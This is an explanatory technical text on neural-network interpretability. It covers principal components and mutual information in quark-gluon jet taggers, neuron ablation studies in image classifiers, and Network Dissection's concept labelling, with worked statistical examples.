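Unlike mutual information, the components depend on the arbitrary scale of each neuron. If output a were ten times larger, the first component would be almost a copy of it. A direction with large variance also doesn't necessarily matter for the classification.

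To measure how much the components matter, Vent and colleagues trained small classifiers on them and calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first component alone gives 0.879 and the first five give 0.901, compared with 0.902 for the full network. Later components can be more useful than earlier ones. The first two together give 0.888, and separately adding the third, fourth or fifth raises this to 0.891, 0.890 or 0.896, although the fifth is the weakest of all on its own.

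### Outputs that are always zero

An earlier study of top-quark jets gives stronger reasons not to interpret pooled outputs one at a time. In *A Detailed Study of Interpretability of Deep Neural Network based Top Taggers*, Khot, Neubauer and Roy (2023) examined a network that computes 256 numbers for each particle and sums each one over the jet. Many of the 256 sums were zero for every jet. A neuron whose output is always zero has no entropy, so it shares no information with any variable, and its normalised mutual information is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

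The sums that did vary had similar distributions for top-quark jets and ordinary jets, but their correlations with each other differed between the two classes. Khot and colleagues conclude that the network holds much of the class information in these correlations. Suppose two outputs a and b each follow the same bell curve in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1, but their correlation is 0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other. Neither output alone gives any information about the class, but their sum does, because its standard deviation is 1.90 in the first class and 0.63 in the second. This example is a continuous version of the "exactly one" neuron, whose two inputs are informative only together.

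Khot and colleagues therefore also computed principal components from the 95 outputs that mattered most to the network's performance. The first component's correlation with jet mass was 0.82 for ordinary jets and 0.64 for top-quark jets. It also correlated strongly with the number of particles, which tends to rise with mass, and the researchers did not separate the two.

### What the components match

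Vent and colleagues compared their components with standard jet variables and about 1,000 other formulas built from the particles' momenta and angles. The correlations below come from the December 2025 version of *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*.

| Component | AUC alone | Designed variable | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.879 | Particle count | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.634 | Width, with the linear effect of particle count removed | 0.84 |
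| 3 | 0.575 | A measure of how evenly particles share the momentum, with the linear effects of count and width removed | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.611 | No strong match | – |
| 5 | 0.549 | Fraction of energy in charged particles | 0.23 |

The variable for the third component is less natural than the other matches. Vent and colleagues tried various combinations and kept those with strong correlations. The best one multiplies an entropy by a ratio of two energy correlations before subtracting the other effects. With this many jets, chance can't explain a correlation of 0.68, but the correlation is that high partly because the variable was built to match the component.

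The first component follows particle count very closely, but the small part of it that doesn't also helps to separate quarks from gluons. A classifier that uses only particle count has an AUC of 0.841, well below the component's 0.879. Adding a measure of how varied the particle types are raises the classifier's AUC to 0.849.

The component and the count could be highly correlated simply because both differ between quark and gluon jets. Vent and colleagues give a single correlation for the two kinds of jet together, so it includes this effect, but the effect is too small to matter much here. If both quantities were normally distributed with equal spread in the two classes, and were related only through the class, their AUCs of 0.879 and 0.841 would produce a correlation of only about 0.37.

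### Particle count or width?

The first component also seems to match jet width, the momentum-weighted average distance of the particles from the jet's axis. The Pearson correlation is 0.74, which an analyst who had tested only width would have considered a good match. An appendix compares the matches with particle count and width using Kendall's tau, which depends only on how the jets rank. Tau is the fraction of jet pairs that two quantities put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. It is 0.82 for particle count and 0.63 for width, so the component orders about 91% of pairs as particle count does and about 82% as width does.

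Vent and colleagues then subtracted the part of the width that rises linearly with particle count:

w⊥ = 0.0016 n − w

where n is the particle count and w the width. They chose the factor 0.0016 to make the correlation between w⊥ and n as small as possible, and the minus sign so that w⊥ would correlate positively with the second component. Tau between w⊥ and the first component is only 0.06, which is close to no relation. They conclude that the component's apparent match with width comes almost entirely from particle count.

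The paper's figures for mutual information disagree. According to the appendix, mutual information with the first component also falls by about a factor of ten, to nearly the value expected from the remaining correlation. But the main table, which uses a nearest-neighbour estimator, gives 0.641 nats for width and 0.212 nats for w⊥, a fall by a factor of three. The remaining correlation would account for only 0.007 nats. Two Gaussian variables would need a correlation of 0.59 to share 0.212 nats.

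The larger figure is plausible because w⊥ still depends on the particle count n. Width cannot be negative, so w⊥ cannot exceed 0.0016 n, which is 0.032 for a jet with 20 particles and 0.096 for one with 60. Any variable that carries information about n therefore also carries information about the range of w⊥, even though w⊥ and n are linearly uncorrelated. The 0.212 nats may be mostly information about particle count that the subtraction did not remove.

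### Conditional mutual information

A better test of the label compares the component with width among jets that have the same number of particles. Conditional mutual information does this:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(x,y,z) log [ p(x,y|z) / (p(x|z) p(y|z)) ]

The conditional mutual information of X and Y given Z is their mutual information at each fixed value of Z, averaged over the values of Z. It is zero if and only if X and Y are independent once Z is known.

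Suppose that a jet's particle count is high or low with equal probability, that a neuron agrees with the count on 90% of jets, and that the width independently agrees with it on 80%. The neuron and the width then agree on 74% of jets, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and they share 0.173 bits. But once we know whether the count is high or low, the width doesn't help predict the neuron. Their mutual information conditional on the count is therefore zero, and "width" would be the wrong label for the neuron.

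Subtracting a straight line is not equivalent to conditioning on a variable, and it can increase the mutual information. Let the count n be 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and let the width w be either 0 or 2n with equal probability. Their correlation is 0.35 and their mutual information is 0.79 bits. The average width at each count is n, so n − w has no correlation with n. But n − w is always either n or −n, so its absolute value gives n exactly, and the mutual information doubles to 1.58 bits. For a neuron that copies n, the mutual information with w conditional on n is zero, as it should be, because the neuron cannot vary once n is fixed.

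The published values already settle part of the question. Conditional mutual information obeys a chain rule, which says that the information X shares with Y and Z together can be added up in either order:

I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

Let X be the first component, Y the width and Z the particle count. The nearest-neighbour estimates of I(X;Z) and I(X;Y) are 1.186 and 0.641 nats. Since I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, I(X;Z|Y) must be at least 1.186 − 0.641 = 0.545 nats. So if the estimates are accurate, the particle count provides a good deal of information about the component beyond what the width provides. These two estimates don't determine whether the width adds any information once the count is known.

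Vent and colleagues could have calculated the missing quantity from their simulated jets. Particle count is a whole number, so they could have grouped jets by count, estimated the mutual information between component and width in each group, and averaged the estimates, weighting each by the number of jets in its group. Shuffling the widths within each group would show how large an estimate to expect by chance.

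Conditional mutual information can also be higher than unconditional mutual information. The "exactly one" neuron has zero mutual information with either coin alone, but 1 bit with each coin once the other is known. Fixing a third variable can therefore reveal a relation as well as explain one away, and the result depends on which variable the analyst fixes.

### Pearson correlation and copulas

Vent and colleagues ranked variables by Pearson correlation because it has fixed bounds and because principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so a linear score divides the credit between them fairly cleanly. The components can still depend on each other nonlinearly. Particle count has a correlation of only 0.01 with the second component but shares 0.108 nats of mutual information with it.

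They also argue that mutual information is hard to compare between components because each component has a different entropy, so a value that looks small for one might already be the maximum for another. This is a fair point about binned variables, but it doesn't hold for continuous ones, where the entropy depends on the units and sets no upper limit on mutual information.

They used copulas to look for relations that correlation misses. A copula describes how two variables depend on each other after each value is replaced by its rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ranking removes the shape of each variable's own distribution but keeps all of their dependence. Ranking is reversible, so it doesn't change the mutual information.

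If two variables follow a joint bell curve, their ranks follow a "Gaussian copula", which is determined by a single correlation, ρ. Mutual information above −½ ln(1 − ρ²) then indicates some other form of dependence. Vent and colleagues fitted five families of copula to the ranks of 100,000 jets and chose the best using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The families differ mainly in the tails, that is, in how often one variable is extreme when the other is.

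The best-fitting copula for the first component and particle count was Gaussian. For the first component and width, it was a Student-t copula with a tail coefficient of 0.39. This means that about 39% of jets with the most extreme values of the component should also have equally extreme widths. For a Gaussian copula, this fraction falls towards zero as the values become more extreme. When w⊥ replaced width, the coefficient was 0.02. Vent and colleagues interpret the heavy tail as another effect of particle count.

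That interpretation probably needs qualifying. If the component were related to width only through particle count, and its relation to particle count were exactly Gaussian, it could not have a heavy tail with width. The coefficients come from the formulas of the fitted curves rather than from counting extreme jets, so at least one of the fits is likely to be inaccurate at the extremes. None of the five families can represent a spread in one variable that grows with the other, as the limit on w⊥ would produce. This could explain why the appendix describes so little remaining dependence when the nearest-neighbour estimate is 0.212 nats.

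The appendix gives a tau of 0.76 between the first component and the variety of particle types, which must be a mistake. Their Pearson correlation is 0.20. A tau of 0.76 would also mean that the two order 88% of jet pairs the same way. For that, the variety of particle types would need an AUC of at least 0.64, but its AUC is 0.60.

### Pythia's directions on Herwig's jets

A label is more useful if it still applies to other data. Vent and colleagues repeated the analysis on jets from Herwig, a program that uses a different model of how quarks and gluons turn into observable particles. They also applied the directions found with Pythia jets to Herwig jets. These performed similarly to the directions found with Herwig jets. They conclude that the principal directions are "relatively universal across generators", but the AUCs for smaller sets of components, listed in an appendix, suggest otherwise.

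| Components used | Pythia jets, Pythia directions | Herwig jets, Herwig directions | Herwig jets, Pythia directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.829 |
| 1 only | 0.879 | 0.811 | 0.641 |
| 2 only | 0.634 | 0.609 | 0.801 |
| 3 only | 0.575 | 0.611 | 0.780 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.828 |

With five components, Pythia's directions lose almost no performance on Herwig jets. But Pythia's first direction, which matched particle count, has an AUC of only 0.641 on those jets, compared with 0.811 for Herwig's own first direction. Removing Pythia's first direction from the set of five lowers the AUC by just 0.001. The second and third directions, which were weak on Pythia jets, provide most of the separation between quark and gluon jets.

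A classifier can score equally well on two sets of components even if no component in one set resembles any in the other. For example, a classifier given a + b and a − b can reconstruct a and b, so the mixing loses no information. The joint AUC shows that the five directions together retain the useful information, but not whether each direction retains its meaning.

The paper does not state whether the 64 outputs for this test came from a network trained on Pythia or on Herwig. Herwig seems more likely, since the full network reaches 0.832 in the comparison, whereas a network trained on Pythia reaches 0.804 on Herwig jets. In that case the drop is not surprising, because training starts from random weights. The seventh output of one network need not correspond to the seventh output of another, so a direction from the first network is an arbitrary mixture in the second. If the outputs came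 from the Pythia network instead, a direction that followed particle count on one simulator's jets would have become much less informative on the other's.

Either way, the label "particle count" describes a direction in one particular network and has to be tested again elsewhere. The simplest test would be to correlate Pythia's first component with particle count on Herwig jets. Vent and colleagues do not report this correlation.

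In a related experiment in the same paper, Vent and colleagues trained a second network ten times to compress the 64 outputs into three numbers, while keeping the numbers uncorrelated and useful for classification. The order of the three numbers is arbitrary, so the team had to rearrange them in seven of the nine later runs to match the first run. They also reversed 13 signs. After this matching, one number consistently followed particle count across runs, with a correlation of 0.86 ± 0.03, and another followed w⊥, with a correlation of 0.76 ± 0.07. The third was less stable.

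### The evidence that remains at a fixed particle count

In *Dissecting flavor tagging with graph neural networks*, Budhraja, Singh and Singh (2026) held particle count fixed instead of subtracting it. They trained the larger ParticleNet on 1.6 million Pythia jets and studied its output rather than its hidden layers. They also matched the quark and gluon samples in transverse momentum, because more energetic jets contain more particles whether a quark or a gluon started them.

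Their results for simple classifiers show how much the designed variables overlap. Among the least energetic jets, particle count alone has an AUC of 0.784. Momentum dispersion, which is large when a few particles carry most of the momentum, has an AUC of 0.773, but the two together reach only 0.793. Width alone reaches only 0.741, but combining it with particle count gives 0.796, slightly more than momentum dispersion does. A classifier with seven variables scores 0.806, and still scores 0.800 without particle count. Particle count is the best single variable, but it would seem almost useless if judged by the effect of removing it, because the other six variables make up for its absence.

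To separate particle count from everything else, Budhraja and colleagues wrote the network's output as a sum of logarithms. Let P be the probability of "gluon" that the network assigns to a jet, and M = ln[P/(1 − P)]. For an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of quark and gluon jets,

M = L + Δ

where L is the logarithm of how much more likely the jet's particle count is for a gluon than for a quark, and Δ is the same for the rest of the jet's structure, given that count. Budhraja and colleagues estimated L directly from the simulated jets and took Δ to be whatever was left over. The split has the same form as the chain rule for information, but it applies to each jet separately.

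Suppose a jet's particle count favours a gluon by 2 to 1, so L = 0.69, and the network gives a gluon probability of 0.3, so M = −0.85. Then Δ is −1.54, which means the remaining evidence favours a quark by about 4.7 to 1 and outweighs the count.

This interpretation requires the network's probabilities to be accurate. Budhraja and colleagues found that, among jets with the same particle count, the average gluon probability was close to the actual fraction of gluons. This check is reassuring but incomplete, because probabilities can be right on average at each count and still be wrong for narrower groups of jets.

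They then selected jets whose particle count favoured the wrong class by at least 2 to 1. A classifier that used only the count would get all of these wrong. The network classified 20% to 34% of them correctly, doing better on more energetic jets. Some of the errors may have been unavoidable, since some quark jets look like gluon jets in every respect. In a toy example with known probabilities, the best possible classifier got only 11% of such gluon jets and 14% of such quark jets right.

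Budhraja and colleagues also tested whether the network responds to width when the particle count stays the same. They multiplied every particle's distance from the jet's axis by a common factor and left the number of particles, their momenta and their types unchanged, so any change in M had to come from Δ. Widening a jet made it more gluon-like in most cases. The effect was largest at low and intermediate counts, where it occurred in 80% to 90% of jets. It persisted when they recalculated the jet's energy and axis to match the new directions.

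Budhraja and colleagues widened a jet by moving all its particles together, so every other measure of its angular size changed too, as it would in a real jet. This avoids a problem that Vent and colleagues had met with Shapley values, which divide a classifier's output among its input variables. The standard calculation fills in some variables with values from other jets and so ignores the correlations between them. In a classifier with four variables, including width, narrow width counted as evidence for a gluon, although narrow jets are more typical of quarks. The attributions made physical sense only after Vent and colleagues replaced width with a ratio that was nearly uncorrelated with particle count.

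Widening gluon jets affected their classification more when the particle count did not clearly indicate a quark or a gluon. When the counts were equally likely for both, widening the jets by up to 50% moved as many as 30% of them from "quark" to "gluon", compared with fewer than 10% when the counts were very low.

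## Whether the most informative neurons are the ones the network needs

Particle count separates quark jets from gluon jets better than any other single variable, yet Budhraja and colleagues' seven-variable classifier scored almost as well without it. Similarly, a network may not need a neuron that carries a lot of information, but may depend on one that carries none on its own. Mutual information cannot show which neurons the network uses, so researchers usually test this by ablation.

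Between 2018 and 2020, several groups compared the two kinds of test on image classifiers. Their designed variable was the image's class, such as which digit it shows. Their results seem to conflict, partly because some groups pooled neurons from different layers and partly because the groups measured different kinds of damage.

### Duplicate neurons and their opposite

Suppose neurons A and B both output 1 for every signal event and 0 for every background event, and the two classes are equally common. Each neuron has 1 bit of mutual information with the class, the maximum possible. The network classifies an event as signal when A + B − 0.5 is positive. This sum is 1.5 for signal and −0.5 for background. If A is fixed at zero, the sum is 0.5 for signal and still −0.5 for background, so every classification remains correct. The same is true if only B is fixed at zero, but fixing both at zero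 lowers the accuracy from 100% to 50%.

Neurons that repeat each other's information in this way are redundant. The effect of removing one also depends on the later weights. If the network classified an event as signal only when A + B − 1.5 was positive, fixing either neuron at zero would make it classify every event as background, even though the other neuron still identified every signal event. Ablation therefore measures how much a trained network depends on a neuron when the network's other weights are unchanged. The information may still be available elsewhere in the network, and further training could restore the performance.

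The opposite case is the "exactly one" relation, in which neither neuron alone has any information about the class. With A fixed at zero, the network's answer simply copies B and is right only half the time. Conditional mutual information distinguishes the two cases:

| Relation between A and B | Bits A shares with the class | Bits A adds once B is known | Accuracy with A fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
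| Duplicates (threshold 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Exactly one is on for signal | 0 | 1 | 50% |

### What to put in a neuron's place

An ablated neuron still passes a value to the next layer, usually zero or the neuron's average activation. Fixing its output at a constant c is equivalent to deleting the neuron and adding w × c to the bias of each neuron it feeds, where w is the connecting weight.

A neuron whose activation always lies between 9 and 11 and whose outgoing weight is 2 contributes between 18 and 22 to a later sum. Setting the neuron to zero lowers that sum by about 20, whereas its normal variation changes the sum by at most 4. Setting it to its mean of 10 removes only that variation. But the mean can also be a value the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 on half of the inputs and 4 on the other half has a mean of 2.

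A third option is to copy the neuron's activation from another, randomly chosen input. The copied value is always realistic by itself, but it may not fit with the other neurons' activations. Roxlo and Reece use this kind of replacement when they apply their activation difference to hidden neurons.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) reports that replacing units with their means did clearly more damage than replacing them with zeros in networks that classify small photographs. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) reports that this does not hold in general. Zeros did less damage in its ReLU networks trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. This is unsurprising, since those networks had already adapted to missing activations.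 Without dropout, means sometimes did less damage. Both papers used zeros for most of their experiments.

### Cumulative ablation

Removing each neuron on its own cannot reveal redundancy, because either of two duplicates would seem useless while the other remained. Cumulative ablation removes neurons one after another without restoring them, and records the accuracy after each removal. An analyst can remove neurons in random order, or rank them by some measure and start from the top or bottom. If the measure reflects importance, removing the lowest-ranked neurons first should reduce accuracy less than random removal, and removing the highest-ranked first should reduce it more.

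Morcos and colleagues first studied whole networks by removing units in random order. Networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that performed best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that performed worst. In these experiments, heavy dependence on a few neurons was therefore a sign that a network performed poorly on new images.

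### Is a class-selective neuron important?

They then tested whether the units most closely tied to one class were the most important. Their networks were a fully connected network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer network for photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer network for a thousand kinds (ImageNet). The last two are convolutional networks, in which a unit is a whole channel that applies the same filter across the image. For each unit, they calculated the selectivity index

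SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all the other classes. The index is 0 if every class produces the same average activation and 1 if only one class activates the unit.

The Spearman rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was only 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10. Many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, and that methods such as activation maximisation may be misleading.

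Selectivity differs from mutual information, as a unit that is fully on for some of ten equally common classes and off for the rest shows:

| Unit is on for | Selectivity index | Mutual information with the class (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One class | 1 | 0.469 |
| Five classes | 0.38 | 1 |

The second unit gives more than twice as much information about the class as the first but has a much lower index. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with mutual information. They found that mutual information was also generally a poor guide to a unit's importance, although the two were somewhat related in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

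### Ranking neurons by information

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, examined the same question with fully connected networks. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (small greyscale images of ten kinds of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with these hidden layers:

| Dataset | Neurons in each hidden layer |
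|---|---|
| MNIST | 100, 100 |
| FashionMNIST | 100, 100 |
| FashionMNIST, small network | 20, 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250, 500, 250, 500 |
| CIFAR-10, "funnel" network | 1,000, 750, 500, 250 |

They trained each design with ReLU neurons and with sigmoid neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Each was trained with no extra constraint, with a penalty on the squares of the weights (L2 regularisation), with dropout, and with dropout plus batch normalisation, which standardises activations during training. For each setting, they trained 50 networks (35 for CIFAR-10) from different random starting weights and averaged the results.

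They ranked the neurons by three quantities. The first was entropy, which ignores the class entirely. The second was mutual information with the class. The third, Kullback–Leibler selectivity, is the largest value over all classes y of

Σ p(t|y) log [ p(t|y) / p(t) ]

where t is the neuron's state. Mutual information is the average of this sum over the classes, so the third quantity gives a high rank to a neuron that singles out one class. For the units in the earlier table, it is 3.32 bits for the one-class unit and 1 bit for the five-class unit.

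All three rankings used two bins, on and off. A ReLU neuron counted as on if its activation was above zero, and a sigmoid neuron if its activation was above 0.5. With two bins, ten classes and the 12,000 MNIST images set aside for the measurement, the upward bias is only about 0.0004 nats. An appendix to the earlier version of the study shows that finer bins barely changed the ablation curves for MNIST and FashionMNIST.

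### Whole-network and within-layer rankings

When Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons of both hidden layers together, their results resembled those of Morcos and colleagues. In MNIST networks with ReLU neurons and L2 regularisation, the accuracy after removing the 101 neurons with the lowest entropy differed by only 0.19 percentage points from the accuracy after removing 101 at random. In networks trained with dropout, removing the lowest-entropy neurons gave an accuracy 51.2 points lower than random removal, so the neurons that were supposed to be least important mattered more than randomly chosen ones.

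This happened because the neurons with low scores were nearly all in the first layer. In the dropout networks, most first-layer neurons had less mutual information with the class than any neuron in the second layer, and entropy followed the same pattern. Removing the lowest 101 therefore removed almost the whole first layer and left the second layer with almost no input. Random removal would have left about half of each layer.

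Ranking the neurons within one layer gave the opposite result. The following table compares the accuracy after removing 80 of the 100 first-layer neurons with the accuracy after removing 80 at random, in percentage points:

| Networks | Ranking | Lowest 80 removed | Highest 80 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU, dropout | Mutual information | +21.9 | −47.4 |
| FashionMNIST, ReLU, L2 | Kullback–Leibler selectivity | +15.2 | −30.7 |
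| MNIST, sigmoid, L2 | Mutual information | +10 | −11 |

Within the first layer, the more informative neurons mattered more. In the second layer of the MNIST networks, the ranking made little difference, and removing even the 50 lowest-ranked neurons hardly affected accuracy. Those neurons were individually informative, so Amjad and colleagues attribute the small effect to redundancy.

They call the reversal an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two first-layer neurons share 0.1 and 0.3 bits with the class, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points. Two second-layer neurons share 0.5 and 0.7 bits, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 3 points. In each layer, removing the more informative neuron lowers accuracy more, but across all four neurons the correlation between information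 and accuracy loss is −0.50.

This probably doesn't explain everything that Morcos and colleagues found. They also calculated the correlation separately for each layer, and in the CIFAR-10 network the negative relation came mainly from the early layers, while the later layers showed no relation. Batch normalisation may account for some of the remaining difference, because their convolutional networks used it. When Amjad and colleagues combined it with dropout on MNIST, removing the 80 first-layer neurons with the lowest Kullback–Leibler selectivity was no better than removing neurons at random.

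The relation also failed in some networks without batch normalisation. In sigmoid networks trained on MNIST with dropout, accuracy was 42.8 points lower after removing the 80 first-layer neurons with the lowest entropy than after removing 80 at random. In the small FashionMNIST network with dropout, removing the first-layer neurons with the *highest* Kullback–Leibler selectivity did less damage than random removal. Amjad and colleagues suggest that this is because each neuron in a layer of only 20 has to help with several classes. Even within a layer, high information or selectivity is only evidence that a neuron matters, and an analyst still has to remove the neuron to check.

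### How many neurons are enough?

Cumulative ablation can also show redundancy among a layer's neurons. In the fourth hidden layer of the first CIFAR-10 network, which has 500 neurons, the 100 with the most mutual information were enough for full performance. Yet Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative neurons before the network lost the ability to classify the images. Some of the neurons ranked between 100 and 250 must therefore have carried information that the top 100 also provided.

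The third hidden layer had much less redundancy. About 70 of its 250 neurons were active. Removing them disabled the network, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. *Understanding Neural Networks with Information Theory*, Geiger's slides on the same work, gives slightly different figures. There, the top 40 neurons were enough, and removing the top 60 destroyed performance. In both sources, the number of neurons that is enough for the network to work is close to the number whose removal disables it.

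The results for the first layer were different again. Removing neurons at random did less damage than removing them in order of mutual information, whether the most or the least informative went first. Ordered removal lowered accuracy almost linearly. Amjad and colleagues suspect synergy, which ranking neurons separately cannot reveal, but they did not measure the information in any group of neurons, so this remains a hypothesis.

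The funnel network exposed a weakness of using only two bins, "on" and "off". More than half of the neurons in its second layer were on for every image, so they had zero entropy and therefore zero mutual information with the class, but removing them reduced accuracy. Their activations could still vary between images, and the two bins don't capture this variation.

### Damage to particular classes

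Overall accuracy can hide the effect of removing a neuron. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured accuracy for each class in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One AlexNet unit responded strongly to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Because there are 365 equally common classes, these two losses together lower overall accuracy by only 0.10 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

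Removing a unit that matters to only one of 365 classes can change overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points, even if the network then gets every image of that class wrong. This helps explain why selective units can seem unimportant. It explains the CIFAR-10 result of Morcos and colleagues less well, because with ten classes the limit is 10 points.

In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, removing a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the units. Some of this drop must come from picking the worst-affected of 365 classes, since with 200 test images each, that class would show a drop even if removing the unit changed the answers at random. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions in the layer's activations instead of single units, and this did less damage to the worst-affected class. They also removed several units one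 after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most harmed a given class. Removing five units this way lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made a negligible difference.

Removing a more selective unit caused a larger drop in accuracy on the worst-affected class but a smaller drop in overall accuracy. Selectivity also helped predict which class would be worst affected. A simple model fitted to three networks identified the correct class, out of 365, for 38% of the units in two other networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units matter to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none.

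### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a neuron that it had during training. It cannot show whether the network had to develop such a neuron in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing what the training procedure rewards:

loss = cross-entropy − α × (average selectivity index)

A negative α penalises selective units, and a positive α encourages them. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

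For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ordinary training gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.6%. Discouraging selectivity with α = −1 lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20, and accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α they tried, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy was only about 25%.

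The networks could have moved the selectivity from single units to directions that combine several units, which the penalty does not measure. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the direction with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, although it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so most of the selectivity had disappeared rather than moved.

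*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) takes these results as a sign that the selectivity of single neurons may be a "red herring". That goes too far if it means that selective neurons in ordinary networks do nothing, because Zhou and colleagues showed that removing them harms particular classes. Their result is compatible with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that a differently trained network can classify just as well without selective neurons. The stage of training may matter too, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning during the first few passes through the data.

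### From classes to designed variables

These experiments mostly concern information about the class, whereas m_T2 and particle count are properties of the input. Morcos and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to neurons that respond to such features. Leavitt and Morcos describe three studies closer to this case, with mixed results. Ukita (2018) found that removing units selective for edge orientation harmed image classification more than removing less selective ones. Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found the same for neurons selective for linguistic features in language networks. But when Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed a well-known neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, the effect on performance was unclear.

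Roxlo and Reece chose L2N12 for its effect on the network's output, so they had some evidence from the start that the network uses the neuron. But that effect may not come from the neuron's information about m_T2, because the activation also varies among events with the same m_T2.

Resampling could test whether the network relies on what L2N12 carries about m_T2 or on other variation in its activation. An analyst would replace the neuron's activation in each event with its activation in another event that has nearly the same m_T2, then repeat the test with replacements drawn from any event. If the network relied only on the information about m_T2, the first replacement would harm its performance little and the second much more. If both did similar harm, the network would be relying mainly on variation that m_T2 does not explain.

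## Labelling the units of image classifiers with visual concepts

Units in image classifiers have far more candidate labels than units in jet classifiers, because people have outlined objects, parts and materials in tens of thousands of photographs. The outlines for one concept form a designed variable that is 1 at each position in an image where the concept appears and 0 elsewhere. A unit in a convolutional network also has a value at every position, so an analyst can check whether it responds to the part of an image that shows the concept. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used this comparison to label units automatically.

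### From activation map to label

Bau and colleagues merged several annotated image collections into one dataset, Broden, with 1,197 concepts. These include objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most annotations mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and software assigned the colour names. The method labels a unit in five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
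2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the concept masks, and mark the positions above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of positions where the unit is on and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
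5. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided that the IoU is above 0.04.

An IoU of 1 would mean that the marked area and the concept coincide everywhere, so 0.04 is a lenient cut-off. Suppose a concept covers 1% of positions. A unit unrelated to it would have an IoU of about 0.003. For a unit with an IoU of 0.04, 12% of the marked area lies on the concept, far more than the 1% expected by chance, but the marked area misses 94% of the concept. The normalised mutual information between the marked area and the concept is only 0.022.

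The fixed threshold also limits the score. A unit that is on at 0.5% of positions cannot have an IoU above 0.04 with a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them, even if the unit is on only where the concept is present. The exact limit varies somewhat because Bau and colleagues calculate the IoU only over images that have labels of the same kind. A low score for a widespread concept may therefore be weak evidence about the unit.

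### How many units received labels

Zhou, Bau and colleagues, in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of slides on the same work, count the units that passed the cut-off with an object as their label:

| Network | Training images | Units labelled with an object | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Places (scenes) | 81 | 40 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet (objects) | 49 | 21 |
| ResNet | Places (scenes) | 774 | 84 |
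| ResNet | ImageNet (objects) | 858 | 75 |

The AlexNet layer has 256 units, so about a third of them received object labels after training on scenes. Many units share a label. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), up to 37 ResNet units match "airplane", while only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The paper also objects that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the cut-off. That seems too harsh, since 774 pass, over a third of the 2,048 units in ResNet's last convolutional layer. The paper is right, however, that Network Dissection does not test whether the network uses the labelled units.

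Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. Raters saw the 15 images that most strongly activated a unit, with the active regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units for which people had already agreed on a description, which in the last layer meant 194 of the 256. Sometimes people and the method chose different kinds of concept, as when people described a unit as responding to windows and the method labelled it "chequered".

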